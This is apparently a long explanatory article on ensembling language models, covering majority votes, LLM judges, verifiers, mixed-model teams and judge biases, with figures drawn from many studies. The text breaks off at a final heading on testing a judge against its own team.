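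In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) had open reasoning models choose among five of their own answers. The vote usually matched or slightly beat the judge, although Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the judge should win clearly with so few candidates. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and two other models gave similar results on competition mathematics. The judge read only the last 5,000 characters of each answer's reasoning, so it may have missed the decisive mistake. AIME, a mathematics competition, has just 30 problems a year, and some of the differences are within the margin of error. Still, the judge gained none of the 16 points available on GPQA-Diamond.

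A judge did much better when it was stronger than the models it judged. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b four answers from small models whenever those answers disagreed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its choices came within half a point of oracle accuracy. With a structured checklist in place of free reasoning, the stronger model beat the vote by 5.0 points on GSM8K, but the small models lost 3.3 points when they used the checklist on their own answers. They corrected 18 wrong majority answers and overturned 57 right ones.

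Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference with a rule for when a judge should overrule a vote. A vote is itself evidence, so the judge's approval has to be stronger evidence:

P(judge approves | correct) ÷ P(judge approves | wrong) > odds that the majority is right ÷ odds that the minority is right

On the GSM8K development questions, an answer with three of four votes was right 77.8 percent of the time (odds of about 3.5 to 1), and an answer with one vote was right 9.7 percent of the time (about 0.11 to 1). To justify choosing the answer with one vote over the answer with three, the judge must be about 32 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. This ratio was 1.6 for the small models checking themselves and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b. A ratio of 1.6 is enough to break a tie, which requires only a ratio above 1, but it is far too low to overrule a three-to-one majority.

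A model can sometimes judge its own answers, as DeepSeek did successfully in Ji and colleagues' replay. The small models that failed had 4 to 12 billion parameters. A judge's usefulness depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones on the questions at hand, which a developer can measure on a few hundred questions with known answers.

A strong judge may be able to answer the question without the team. *Selecting or Solving?* tests this by running each judge with and without the candidates. On TempCompass, a test about events in videos, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 chose correctly from eight candidates 87.2 percent of the time, while the vote scored 79.2 percent. But Muse scored about one point higher when it answered alone, so a user would have done better to ask it directly.

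The result was different on Video-Holmes, which requires more reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.1 percent alone and 62.0 percent with the candidates, 3.1 points above the vote, so both the team and the judge contributed. But the lead over the vote is uncertain. The researchers say that their strongest result on this test did not hold up once they counted only answers from the candidate list and corrected for the number of comparisons. A much weaker judge, Phi-3.5, scored 7.1 points below the vote. On VRBench, where the vote already scored 91 percent, Muse lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, which matches the harm that Ji and colleagues found on easy questions.

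The other studies lack this comparison. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how gpt-oss-120b would do by itself. Ji and colleagues' replay compares the judge with the stored candidates, not with a fresh answer that the judge's model gives when shown only the question. Some of the gains in both studies may therefore come from the judge solving the problem itself.

### Why a verifier changes the pattern

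A vote or a judge can draw only on the question, the candidate answers and what the models already know. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that repeated attempts make a correct candidate more likely to appear but do not identify it. Identifying it takes another signal, such as running the code, checking a proof or consulting a reviewer with relevant information. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) notes that a perfect verifier would select a correct answer whenever at least one candidate was correct.

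Real checks make mistakes, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates how much these cost. Suppose each candidate for a question is correct with probability p. The check accepts a correct candidate with probability a and a wrong one with probability f, and the team reports one of the accepted candidates at random. As the number of candidates grows, accuracy approaches

ceiling = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × f)

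For a hard question with p = 0.2, the ceiling is 100 percent if the check accepts every correct candidate and no wrong ones. If it also accepts 5 percent of the wrong ones, the ceiling falls to 83 percent. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a judge chosen at random from eight language models accepted 93.1 percent of correct answers and 50.7 percent of wrong ones. At those rates, the ceiling for the question with p = 0.2 is only 31 percent, however many candidates are generated.

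A good verifier can therefore help most where voting has stopped improving. On another set of mathematics problems, majority voting with Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, levelled off near 43 percent accuracy. After thousands of attempts per problem, however, the model had produced at least one correct answer for 98 percent of the problems, so a perfect verifier could have reached 98 percent accuracy by selecting those answers.

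Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, to 53.4 percent, and left final accuracy almost unchanged. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, using nine calls added 1.2 to 4.8 points.

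Tests that run a program can miss errors too. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with a more thorough version. The original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31 percent of those from the much more capable GPT-4o. Better models make subtler mistakes, so tests that were adequate for one model may be too weak for the next. A proof checker is much less likely to miss an error in a proof, but it checks only the formal statement it receives. If an agent mistranslates the user's question, the checker can accept a valid proof of something the user never asked.

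## Does a team of different models help?

Building a team from different companies' models can help, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But different models also share more mistakes than one might expect, and a weak member can hurt the team more than its variety helps.

### What extra votes are worth

The case for a varied team goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, and each voter picks the correct one with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one-half, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one-half, adding voters makes one less likely.

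When five voters are each right 70 percent of the time, the probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five voters made independent errors and each were right only 40 percent of the time, the majority would be right 32 percent of the time, so one voter would do better than five.

The theorem fails if the voters err together. The correlation ρ between two voters' errors is 0 if a mistake by one gives no information about the other, and 1 if they always err on the same questions. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations a set of correlated ones is worth. Applied to n voters, it gives

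effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, eight voters count as 8 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.8, independent voters. Adding more would hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2 here.

This formula describes how much an average varies, so it does not directly give the accuracy of a majority, which depends on how the errors coincide. Suppose the five voters who are right 70 percent of the time all copy the same answer on half of the questions and vote independently on the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and the majority is right about 77 percent of the time instead of 84 percent. Even an unlimited number of such voters would reach only 85 percent.

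### Do different models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, so a team of the best models is more likely to share errors. Some of this agreement may come from the test, MMLU, which has mistakes in its answer key. When the key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong together.

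The overlap was even greater on Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for effective votes to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent votes. Their combined vote scored 72.0 percent, while the best model alone scored 71.8 percent. In a simulation where the same models made independent errors, the vote scored about 94 percent.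 On two related sets of questions, the actual vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best model.

Kohli counts an answer as correct if it matches the majority opinion of 100 people, and he deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings. Still, when all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9 percent of the time, so a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be.

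Different models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o and older Claude and Gemini models on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, three forecasters provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The study cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors.

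Choosing models from different families makes their errors less correlated, but the benefit can be very small. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models accepted a false claim almost as often in different-family pairs (8.9 percent of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8 percent). With a second kind of probe, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

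The reason is that correlation is only part of what makes two models fail together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models from one family each accept 20 percent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will then accept the same false claim in 9.8 percent of cases. If an equally accurate model from another family replaces one of them and the correlation falls to 0.26, the figure falls to 8.2 percent. But if the new model accepts 25 percent of false claims, the figure is 9.5 percent at that same correlation, so most of the benefit is lost.

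A judge that selects one of several answers can succeed unless they are all wrong, and correlations between pairs of models do not show how often that happens. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted how often all the models failed on the same question. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, all 67 models failed on 5.2 percent of the problems. On multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond, the 52 models never all failed on the same question. When Chen removed the answer options, 10 of 79 questions had no correct answer from any model. Lucky guesses therefore make a varied team look more capable on multiple-choice tests than it is.

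### Mixed teams or copies of the best model?

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented the best-known design for a mixed team. Several models, called proposers, answer a request separately. Each model in the next layer reads all of these answers and writes a new one. After one or more such layers, a single model, called the aggregator, writes the final answer. This is synthesis, because the prompt calls for a refined answer instead of a copy of an existing one.

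The team of six open models, arranged in three layers, scored 65.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5 percent for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. AlpacaEval contains 805 everyday instructions. An evaluator based on GPT-4 compares each response with one GPT-4 wrote, and the score is a win rate adjusted for response length. The score therefore measures GPT-4's preferences, which don't always match what is correct.

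Wang and colleagues credited part of the gain to variety. In a two-layer version, six different proposers scored 61.3 percent, while six answers from one model scored 56.7 percent. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with the same six models. Its Self-MoA method, which takes all six answers from the strongest of those models, WizardLM-2-8x22B, scored 65.7 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for the mixed team.

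The results disagree much less than the conclusions:

| Source of the answers | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Six different models | 61.3% | 59.1% |
| Qwen1.5-110B only | 56.7% | – |
| WizardLM only | 63.8% | 65.7% |

Wang and colleagues' main comparison used copies of Qwen1.5-110B, which scores 43.9 percent alone, while WizardLM scores more than 50 percent. Their table on which models suit which role shows that a team with WizardLM as the only proposer beat the mixed team. In both studies, copies of the best model did better than the mixed team, and copies of a weaker model did worse.

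Li and colleagues then measured the trade-off in more than 70 teams on tests of general knowledge, code and mathematics. Teams did better when their members were more accurate and when their answers were more varied. A typical difference in accuracy mattered 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as a typical difference in variety, depending on the test.

Copying the best model also requires knowing which one is best. Li and colleagues combined the three tests and compared teams drawn from a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model. The best mixed team averaged 60.0 percent, and copies of the best all-round model averaged 59.7 percent. Choosing the right specialist for each test and copying it gave 62.7 percent. Mixing specialists therefore works less well than choosing one if the developer can tell which kind of question has arrived.

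Chen found much the same with newer models and a majority vote. Across all 455 possible trios of 15 models, the vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one. When the models were closer in accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated answers, so three different models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes and three repeated answers to about 1.2. On MATH-500 the advantage of using different models was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

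Weaker models can still be useful when their outputs are numbers or rankings that software can average. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) tested how well models predict which parts of a text hold readers' attention. The average of four weaker models at least matched the best one, probably because some of their errors cancelled out. Averaging doesn't work when the models must choose between treatments, such as thiamine and lorazepam.

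### How good must the judge be?

Lu Hong and Scott Page showed in 2004 that a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual solvers, who may search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places. But in their model, everyone can see how good each solution is, so the group always keeps the better of two, as if it had a perfect judge.

In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev calculate how good an imperfect judge must be. Let M be the average quality of a mixed team's candidates, and O the average quality of its best candidate on each task. If the judge has selector quality s, from 0 for a random pick to 1 for a perfect one, the average quality of its pick is

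Q = M + s × (O − M)

For a team of copies, Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that the candidates are all equally good. The result is then μ_best, the average quality of the best model, whichever copy the judge picks. The two teams do equally well when M + s × (O − M) = μ_best, which gives the threshold

s* = (μ_best − M) ÷ (O − M)

Suppose the best model has an average quality of 0.70. A mixed team includes weaker models, so its average is 0.62, but its best candidate averages 0.82. The threshold for selector quality is (0.70 − 0.62) ÷ (0.82 − 0.62) = 0.40. With the selector quality of 0.61 that GPT-5 reached in Landesberg's paired comparisons, the mixed team would reach about 0.74 and beat the copies. With the 0.21 from separate scores, it would reach 0.66, and the copies would be better.

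The equation for Q follows directly from the definition of selector quality. The assumption that copies are equally good is much less secure.

Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that this threshold resolves the dispute over Mixture-of-Agents. Synthesis blends the candidates instead of picking the best, so they treat its selector quality as about 0, which would explain why Li and colleagues' mixed team lost. But Wang and colleagues' mixed team also used synthesis, and it won. The simpler explanation is that the two studies compared their mixed teams with copies of different models, and copying a weaker model lowers μ_best.

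Maryanskyy and colleagues also say that neither study varied how the team combined its answers. But Wang and colleagues did compare synthesis with having a model select one of the six proposals, and synthesis did much better. The theory predicts the opposite, unless the model was very poor at selecting.

### The experiment on 42 tasks

To test the theory, Maryanskyy and colleagues ran teams of three on 42 tasks, including programming, fiction, policy questions, logic and summaries. One team was made up of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and another was three copies of Claude Opus. A panel of three smaller models compared the answers in pairs and selected one. The researchers also tried combining the mixed team's answers by vote, in which each agent chose its favorite, and by synthesis, in which Claude Sonnet wrote a new answer from all three.

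The panel then compared each team's output with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the two did equally well. Because the judges were evaluating answers they had selected, the researchers later repeated the evaluation with judges who had not selected any.

| Team and method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team, judge selects | 0.810 | 0.611 |
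| Three copies of Opus, judge selects | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Mixed team, vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Mixed team, synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original figures suggest that a mixed team and a judge help only when used together. But the design favors this result, because the same panel selects the team's answer and then compares it with the single answer from Opus. If the panel likes long answers, for example, it will select a long one and then prefer it to Opus's. The panel has less opportunity to do this with the copies, because their answers are so similar, and none with the vote or the synthesis, because it did not choose their output.

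With independent judges, the main results kept the same order, but the mixed team's lead over the other three methods shrank by 53 to 67 percent. These figures come from only two judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5, because the researchers excluded a third, GPT-4o-mini, which rated 99.6 percent of its comparisons as ties. Gemini 2.0 Flash may favor Gemini 2.5 Pro, since judges sometimes prefer answers from their own model family.

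The original judges also disagreed sharply. Claude Sonnet gave the mixed team a win rate of 0.958, while DeepSeek gave it 0.595. DeepSeek had the least reason to favor any agent, because it was the only judge from a different family than all of them. It rated the three copies of Opus slightly higher, at 0.619, so variety brought no advantage by its scores.

Another problem is that the researchers compared every team only with Opus working alone. If the judges preferred Gemini's answers to those from Opus, a team that included Gemini would win even if the other two models contributed nothing. This preference might also explain the surprising rise in the mixed team's win rate, to 0.929 (0.726 with independent judges), when the smaller Claude Haiku replaced GPT-5.4. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise, but they had not planned this comparison.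 Running GPT-5.4 and Gemini alone would have tested whether the judges just preferred Gemini's answers.

Synthesis came last with both sets of judges, so its failure here is the firmest result. The model that wrote the synthesis may be more to blame than the method, because Claude Sonnet was rewriting the work of stronger models. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the score for the same six proposals ranged from 41.5 to 61.3 percent depending on which model wrote the final answer. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) found that synthesis beat the selection methods it tested on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Sometimes the synthesized answer was correct even though all the candidates were wrong.

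### When do copies differ enough to need a judge?

The three copies of Opus gave the judge almost nothing to choose between. Three independent judges made 756 comparisons among the copies' answers and the single answer from Opus, and called all of them ties. Yet when Ji and colleagues had a judge choose among repeated samples from one model, the judge's choices beat the vote by about five points.

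The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. If one model writes three essays on organ allocation, they may make similar points equally well, so it hardly matters which one the user receives. Its three answers to the medical question can also be similar in style, but they differ completely in value because one ends with thiamine and the others with lorazepam. When a model gets a question right only some of the time, its own samples include both good and bad candidates.

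Ji and colleagues' prompts also pointed the samples to different answer options, while all the copies of Opus received the same prompt. Ji and colleagues had an answer key, whereas Maryanskyy and colleagues relied on judges' preferences, so a tie could mean that two answers were equally good or that the judge could not tell them apart. GPT-4o-mini almost always declared a tie, so its verdicts are little help in working out which was the case.

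If copies do differ, the mixed team needs a better judge than s* suggests, because the copies benefit from selection too. Let O_copies be the average quality of the best copy. With the same selector quality for both teams, the threshold becomes

s* = (μ_best − M) ÷ ((O − M) − (O_copies − μ_best))

In the earlier example, suppose the best of the copies averages 0.78 instead of 0.70. The threshold then rises from 0.40 to 0.08 ÷ (0.20 − 0.08), or about 0.67. A judge with a selector quality of 0.61 would now do slightly better with the copies.

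## What makes a judge unreliable?

A judge can choose the worse answer because of its place in the list or its length. Developers can detect such a bias by changing one feature of the answers and checking whether the verdict changes. Errors that the judge shares with the agents are harder to detect, because the judge approves the wrong answer regardless of its position or length.

The work that established language models as judges already identified several biases. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a test built on open-ended conversations. According to *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), Zheng's team found that GPT-4's preferences agreed well with people's, but that judges favored answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own text.

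### Order of presentation

To test for position bias, a developer asks the judge about the same two answers twice, with the order reversed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this with 21 judges on MT-Bench and calculated

position bias = |share of verdicts for the first answer − 0.5|

A judge can favor an answer because of its position. One test for this bias shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and a judge that ignores order scores 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.192, which means it chose the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time. Repeating the question in the same order does not reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly because it favored the same position each time.

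A judge with a low average position bias can still give many unstable verdicts. If it picks whichever answer comes first in half of the doubtful pairs and whichever comes second in the other half, its average bias is 0, even though order decides all of those verdicts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, therefore counted the pairs on which a judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 7.2 percent of pairs when models of very different ability had written the answers, and on 25.0 percent when one model had written them all. For the chat version of GPT-5, the figures were 14.3 and 43.6 percent. Some of these changes were between a preference and a tie, and some may have been random. Still, both judges were less consistent when one model had written all the answers, as happens in a team of copies.

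More recent tests found similar rates. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges comparing chatbot replies that contained advertising changed an average of 31.4 percent of their verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that had to pick a winner changed between 24 and 53 percent of theirs.

The same judge can favor the first answer on one task and the second on another. GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). When it compared news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it favored the second summary in 273 of the 329 comparisons where order affected its choice. A developer therefore can't correct for this bias with a figure from someone else's test.

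The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in both orders. Suppose a judge recognises the better answer in 60 of 100 pairs and picks whichever comes first in the other 40. Judging each pair once, in random order, gives about 80 correct verdicts. Asking in both orders gives 60 consistent verdicts, all correct, and 40 contradictions. The contradictions identify the pairs on which the judge should abstain, and the system can send those to a stronger judge, a vote or the user. If the software instead settles them at random, about 80 verdicts are correct, the same as with a single call.

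When a judge changes its choice because two options are shown in the opposite order, its explanations may still be useful. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked judges to choose between an original research design and a copy with a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in only one of the two orders, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw 92.0 percent of the time, according to another model that checked. Comparing the judge's two explanations is therefore likely to work better than picking one of its answers at random.

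### Length and style

Norman and colleagues also measured the correlation between the verdicts and the difference in length between the answers. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, while the 2023 research they cite found much larger length effects. The low correlation is encouraging, but they used only one set of instructions and did not control for the quality of the answers. Longer answers are sometimes better because they leave less out, so even an unbiased judge might prefer them. A more direct test is to pad an answer with repetition and see whether the judge starts to prefer it.

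Judges can also respond to other features of the writing. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that AI reviewers could score a scientific paper significantly higher after a language model rewrote it. The same test works in a team. A model rewrites a candidate answer in a more polished style without changing its content, and the judge compares the two versions.

Clear criteria can make a judge more reliable. Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, which reduced self-contradictions by 16.1 percent. Verma and colleagues found that asking for a separate score on each criterion brought one judge 4.8 to 6.5 points closer to the correct scores. With another judge and another set of answers, separate scores helped on easier tasks but lowered agreement by 0.8 points on hard ones.

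### Preference for its own text

A developer needs an independent standard to measure self-preference, because a judge that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. Verma and colleagues used a program that scored plans for using software tools. When GPT-5.4 scored the order of the steps, it showed a bias of 0.172 in favor of its own plans on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.008 or less elsewhere. They noticed this only after the experiment and could not repeat it with the same version of the model, so the result is a reason to test for self-preference but a poor estimate of its usual size.

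Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers is easy and probably worthwhile. In the voting experiment by Tian and colleagues, GPT-5 voted for itself more often when it could see which model had written each answer. But hiding names doesn't change the writing style, so a judge may still favor text that resembles its own.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) attached different statements to identical papers and found that disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change the rating from any of six AI reviewers. However, these statements didn't identify the model, unlike the names in Tian and colleagues' experiment.

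A developer can also choose a judge from a different model family than any of the agents. This removes the most obvious reason for favoritism, but the judge may still make the same mistakes as the agents. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, models from different families accepted the same false claims almost as often as models from the same family.

### Confidence

Agents often write as if they were certain, which raises the question of whether a judge should take this into account. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, studied debates about essay grades in which one agent argued for a range of scores and another criticised its argument. They measured confidence by the probability that the model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned to each token it wrote. GPT-5-mini rated how well each argument followed its instructions, justified its claims and used evidence. It also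 flagged severe failures, such as invented evidence.

More confident arguments tended to get better ratings. The correlation averaged 0.335 for the agent proposing a range and 0.177 for the critic. Confidence also separated arguments with severe failures from the rest 80.4 percent of the time for the proposer and 63.4 percent for the critic, compared with 50 percent by chance. These figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising confidence and reported the strongest result in each case.

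Keramati and colleagues reported how confidence related to another model's ratings, but did not test whether confident or highly rated arguments led to the right grade. They proposed to test this and to extend the work to mathematics and factual questions. Token probabilities also differ from a confident tone, which is what a judge normally encounters. To test whether tone matters, a developer can present the same argument to the judge once in confident wording and once in hesitant wording. If the verdict changes, software can remove statements of confidence before the judge reads the candidates.

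### Does a reference answer help?

A reference answer should make judging much easier, but only if the judge uses it sensibly. Verma and colleagues tested this with 3,808 office tasks, each in an easy, a medium and a hard version. Five models wrote plans that specified which software tools to call, with what inputs and in what order. Six judges scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four points: its choice of tools, their inputs, their order and whether it covered the whole request. A program scored the same points by comparing the plan with a known correct one. The judges' agreement with the program was

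agreement = 100 × average of (1 − |program's score − judge's score|)

The table gives the average agreement of three judges across the plans from all five models.

| Judge | Easy, with reference | Easy, without | Hard, with reference | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 92.3% | 90.6% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4% | 91.0% | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 90.7% | 78.0% | 78.7% |

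On hard tasks, the reference helped every judge except Gemini. On easy tasks, it made GPT-5.4 and Gemini less accurate, mostly because they marked down plans that did the same job in a different order from the reference.

Verma and colleagues then gave two judges the reference for a different task. QwQ-32B scored almost the same as it had without a reference, so it apparently ignored the irrelevant one. Gemini's agreement on hard plans from one model fell from 84.6 to 78.9 percent, the same as with the correct reference in that test. This fall more likely happened because having any reference made Gemini mark more strictly. Verma and colleagues conclude instead that Gemini relied too heavily on whatever reference it received, but the wrong reference named different tools, so a judge that followed it literally would have rejected nearly every plan and scored far lower.

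If a question has several valid answers, the instructions should therefore say so and tell the judge which differences from the reference are acceptable.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Suppose the agents' preferred answer is right 60 percent of the time, and the judge approves 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. By Iyengar's formula for imperfect checks, an answer the judge approves is right 87 percent of the time. Now suppose the judge has learned the same misconceptions as the agents and approves 70 percent of their wrong answers. The figure falls to 66 percent, only six percentage points above the original 60. Swapping the order of the candidates or hiding their authors would not correct these shared misconceptions.

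AgentJudgeBench contains signs that judges share errors. On hard tasks without a reference, the six judges' average agreement with the program differed by less than two percentage points, although the judges ranged from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5.4. Combining all six gave 79.5 percent agreement, slightly less than the best judge's 79.8 percent. Part of the problem was that the instructions made full marks the default. Changing the default to half marks raised agreement by 4.1 to 5.6 points on plans from the two weakest models, but by at most one point on plans from the other three.

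Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a study of scientific peer review by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, which used 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Eight models from different families reviewed the papers, and nine AI judges read reviews and recommended whether to accept each paper. In one case, all nine judges recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the original human reviews instead, most agreed with the rejection.

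All nine judges disagreed with the conference's decision on the same 11.2 percent of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they read human ones. If each judge had disagreed half the time, independently of the others, all nine would have disagreed on only 0.2 percent of submissions. Their verdicts clearly had a common cause, which could be the reviews they read, tendencies the models share or a mistake by the conference.

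A conference's decision on any one paper is a weak standard. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees' average scores had a correlation of only about 0.58. Another committee might have accepted the paper that all nine judges liked. Human review may also be becoming a weaker standard. According to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), reviewers' criticisms of the same paper now overlap more than they used to, partly because some reviewers use language models.

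The judges disagreed with the conference more often after reading AI reviews than after reading human ones. Unreliable conference decisions alone don't explain this difference, since both figures use the same decisions. But the comparison favors the human reviews, because the conference had them when it made its decisions. A judge that reads the same reviews is more likely to reach the same conclusion, even if the reviews are wrong. So the study is better evidence that AI reviews change decisions than that they make them worse.

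Wei and colleagues' other results are more direct evidence of shared blind spots. The eight AI reviews together missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel of eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as two or three human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings became more alike but no closer to human ratings. However, the main measure of missed weaknesses excluded problems that only the AI reviewers had found.

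Individual AI reviews can still be very good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found them better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that 82 to 86 percent of the criticisms from three AI reviewers were correct, compared with 92 percent for the top-rated human reviewers and 79 percent for the lowest-rated. But the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did, so a second good AI review may give a judge little new information.

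### What can catch a shared mistake?

Several reviewers are useful if they notice different things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is worrying for a judge, since an argument for the wrong answer may read well because it leaves out an inconvenient fact. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate as a team adds reviewers.

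When an outside check is available, it is safer than relying on the judge's opinion. It can supply facts that neither the agents nor the judge had, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. A judge without such information may also reject a new but valid approach because it looks unfamiliar, as You and colleagues point out.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues built a reviewer that retrieves cited papers, checks mathematics with computer algebra and runs code to check numbers. They compared it with eleven other systems on 357 errors planted in 30 papers. It was the best at finding citation errors in astrophysics but had no lead in machine learning, where the other models seem to know the literature better. Looking things up therefore helps a judge most when it does not already know the answer.

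### Panels and debates among judges

A team can use several judges when it can't settle a question by looking something up or running a test. Feng and colleagues tested panels of three models, combining their verdicts without having the models discuss them. They also tested ChatEval, in which copies of one model play different roles, such as critic and scientist, and debate before deciding. The table shows how often the verdict on a pair of answers was inconsistent when the order of the answers changed.

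| Judge | Answers from different models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three strong models | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Panel of those three | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best of three weaker models | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Panel of those three | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-4B in a debate | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-30B in a debate | 26.1% | 51.8% |

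The panels helped slightly, but debate made verdicts less stable in three of the four comparisons, and changing the roles, the number of rounds or the order of speaking did not solve the problem. The exception was Qwen3-30B when it judged pairs of answers from one model. Its inconsistency rate before debate was 64.9 percent, which looks odd because the same model alone was inconsistent on only 41.3 percent of such pairs in the study's main test. Compared with that lower figure, debate made these verdicts less stable too.

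A likely reason is that each order starts a new debate, and an early remark can send the two debates in different directions. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites a study that found a related effect in people. After discussing grant applications, reviewers on the same panel agreed more with each other, while different panels agreed less.

These figures measure consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. But a judge that contradicts itself must sometimes be wrong, and among the 13 models Feng and colleagues tested, the less consistent judges made more errors. Developers who want several judges should collect their verdicts separately, just as they would the agents' first answers.

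### Testing a judge on its own team

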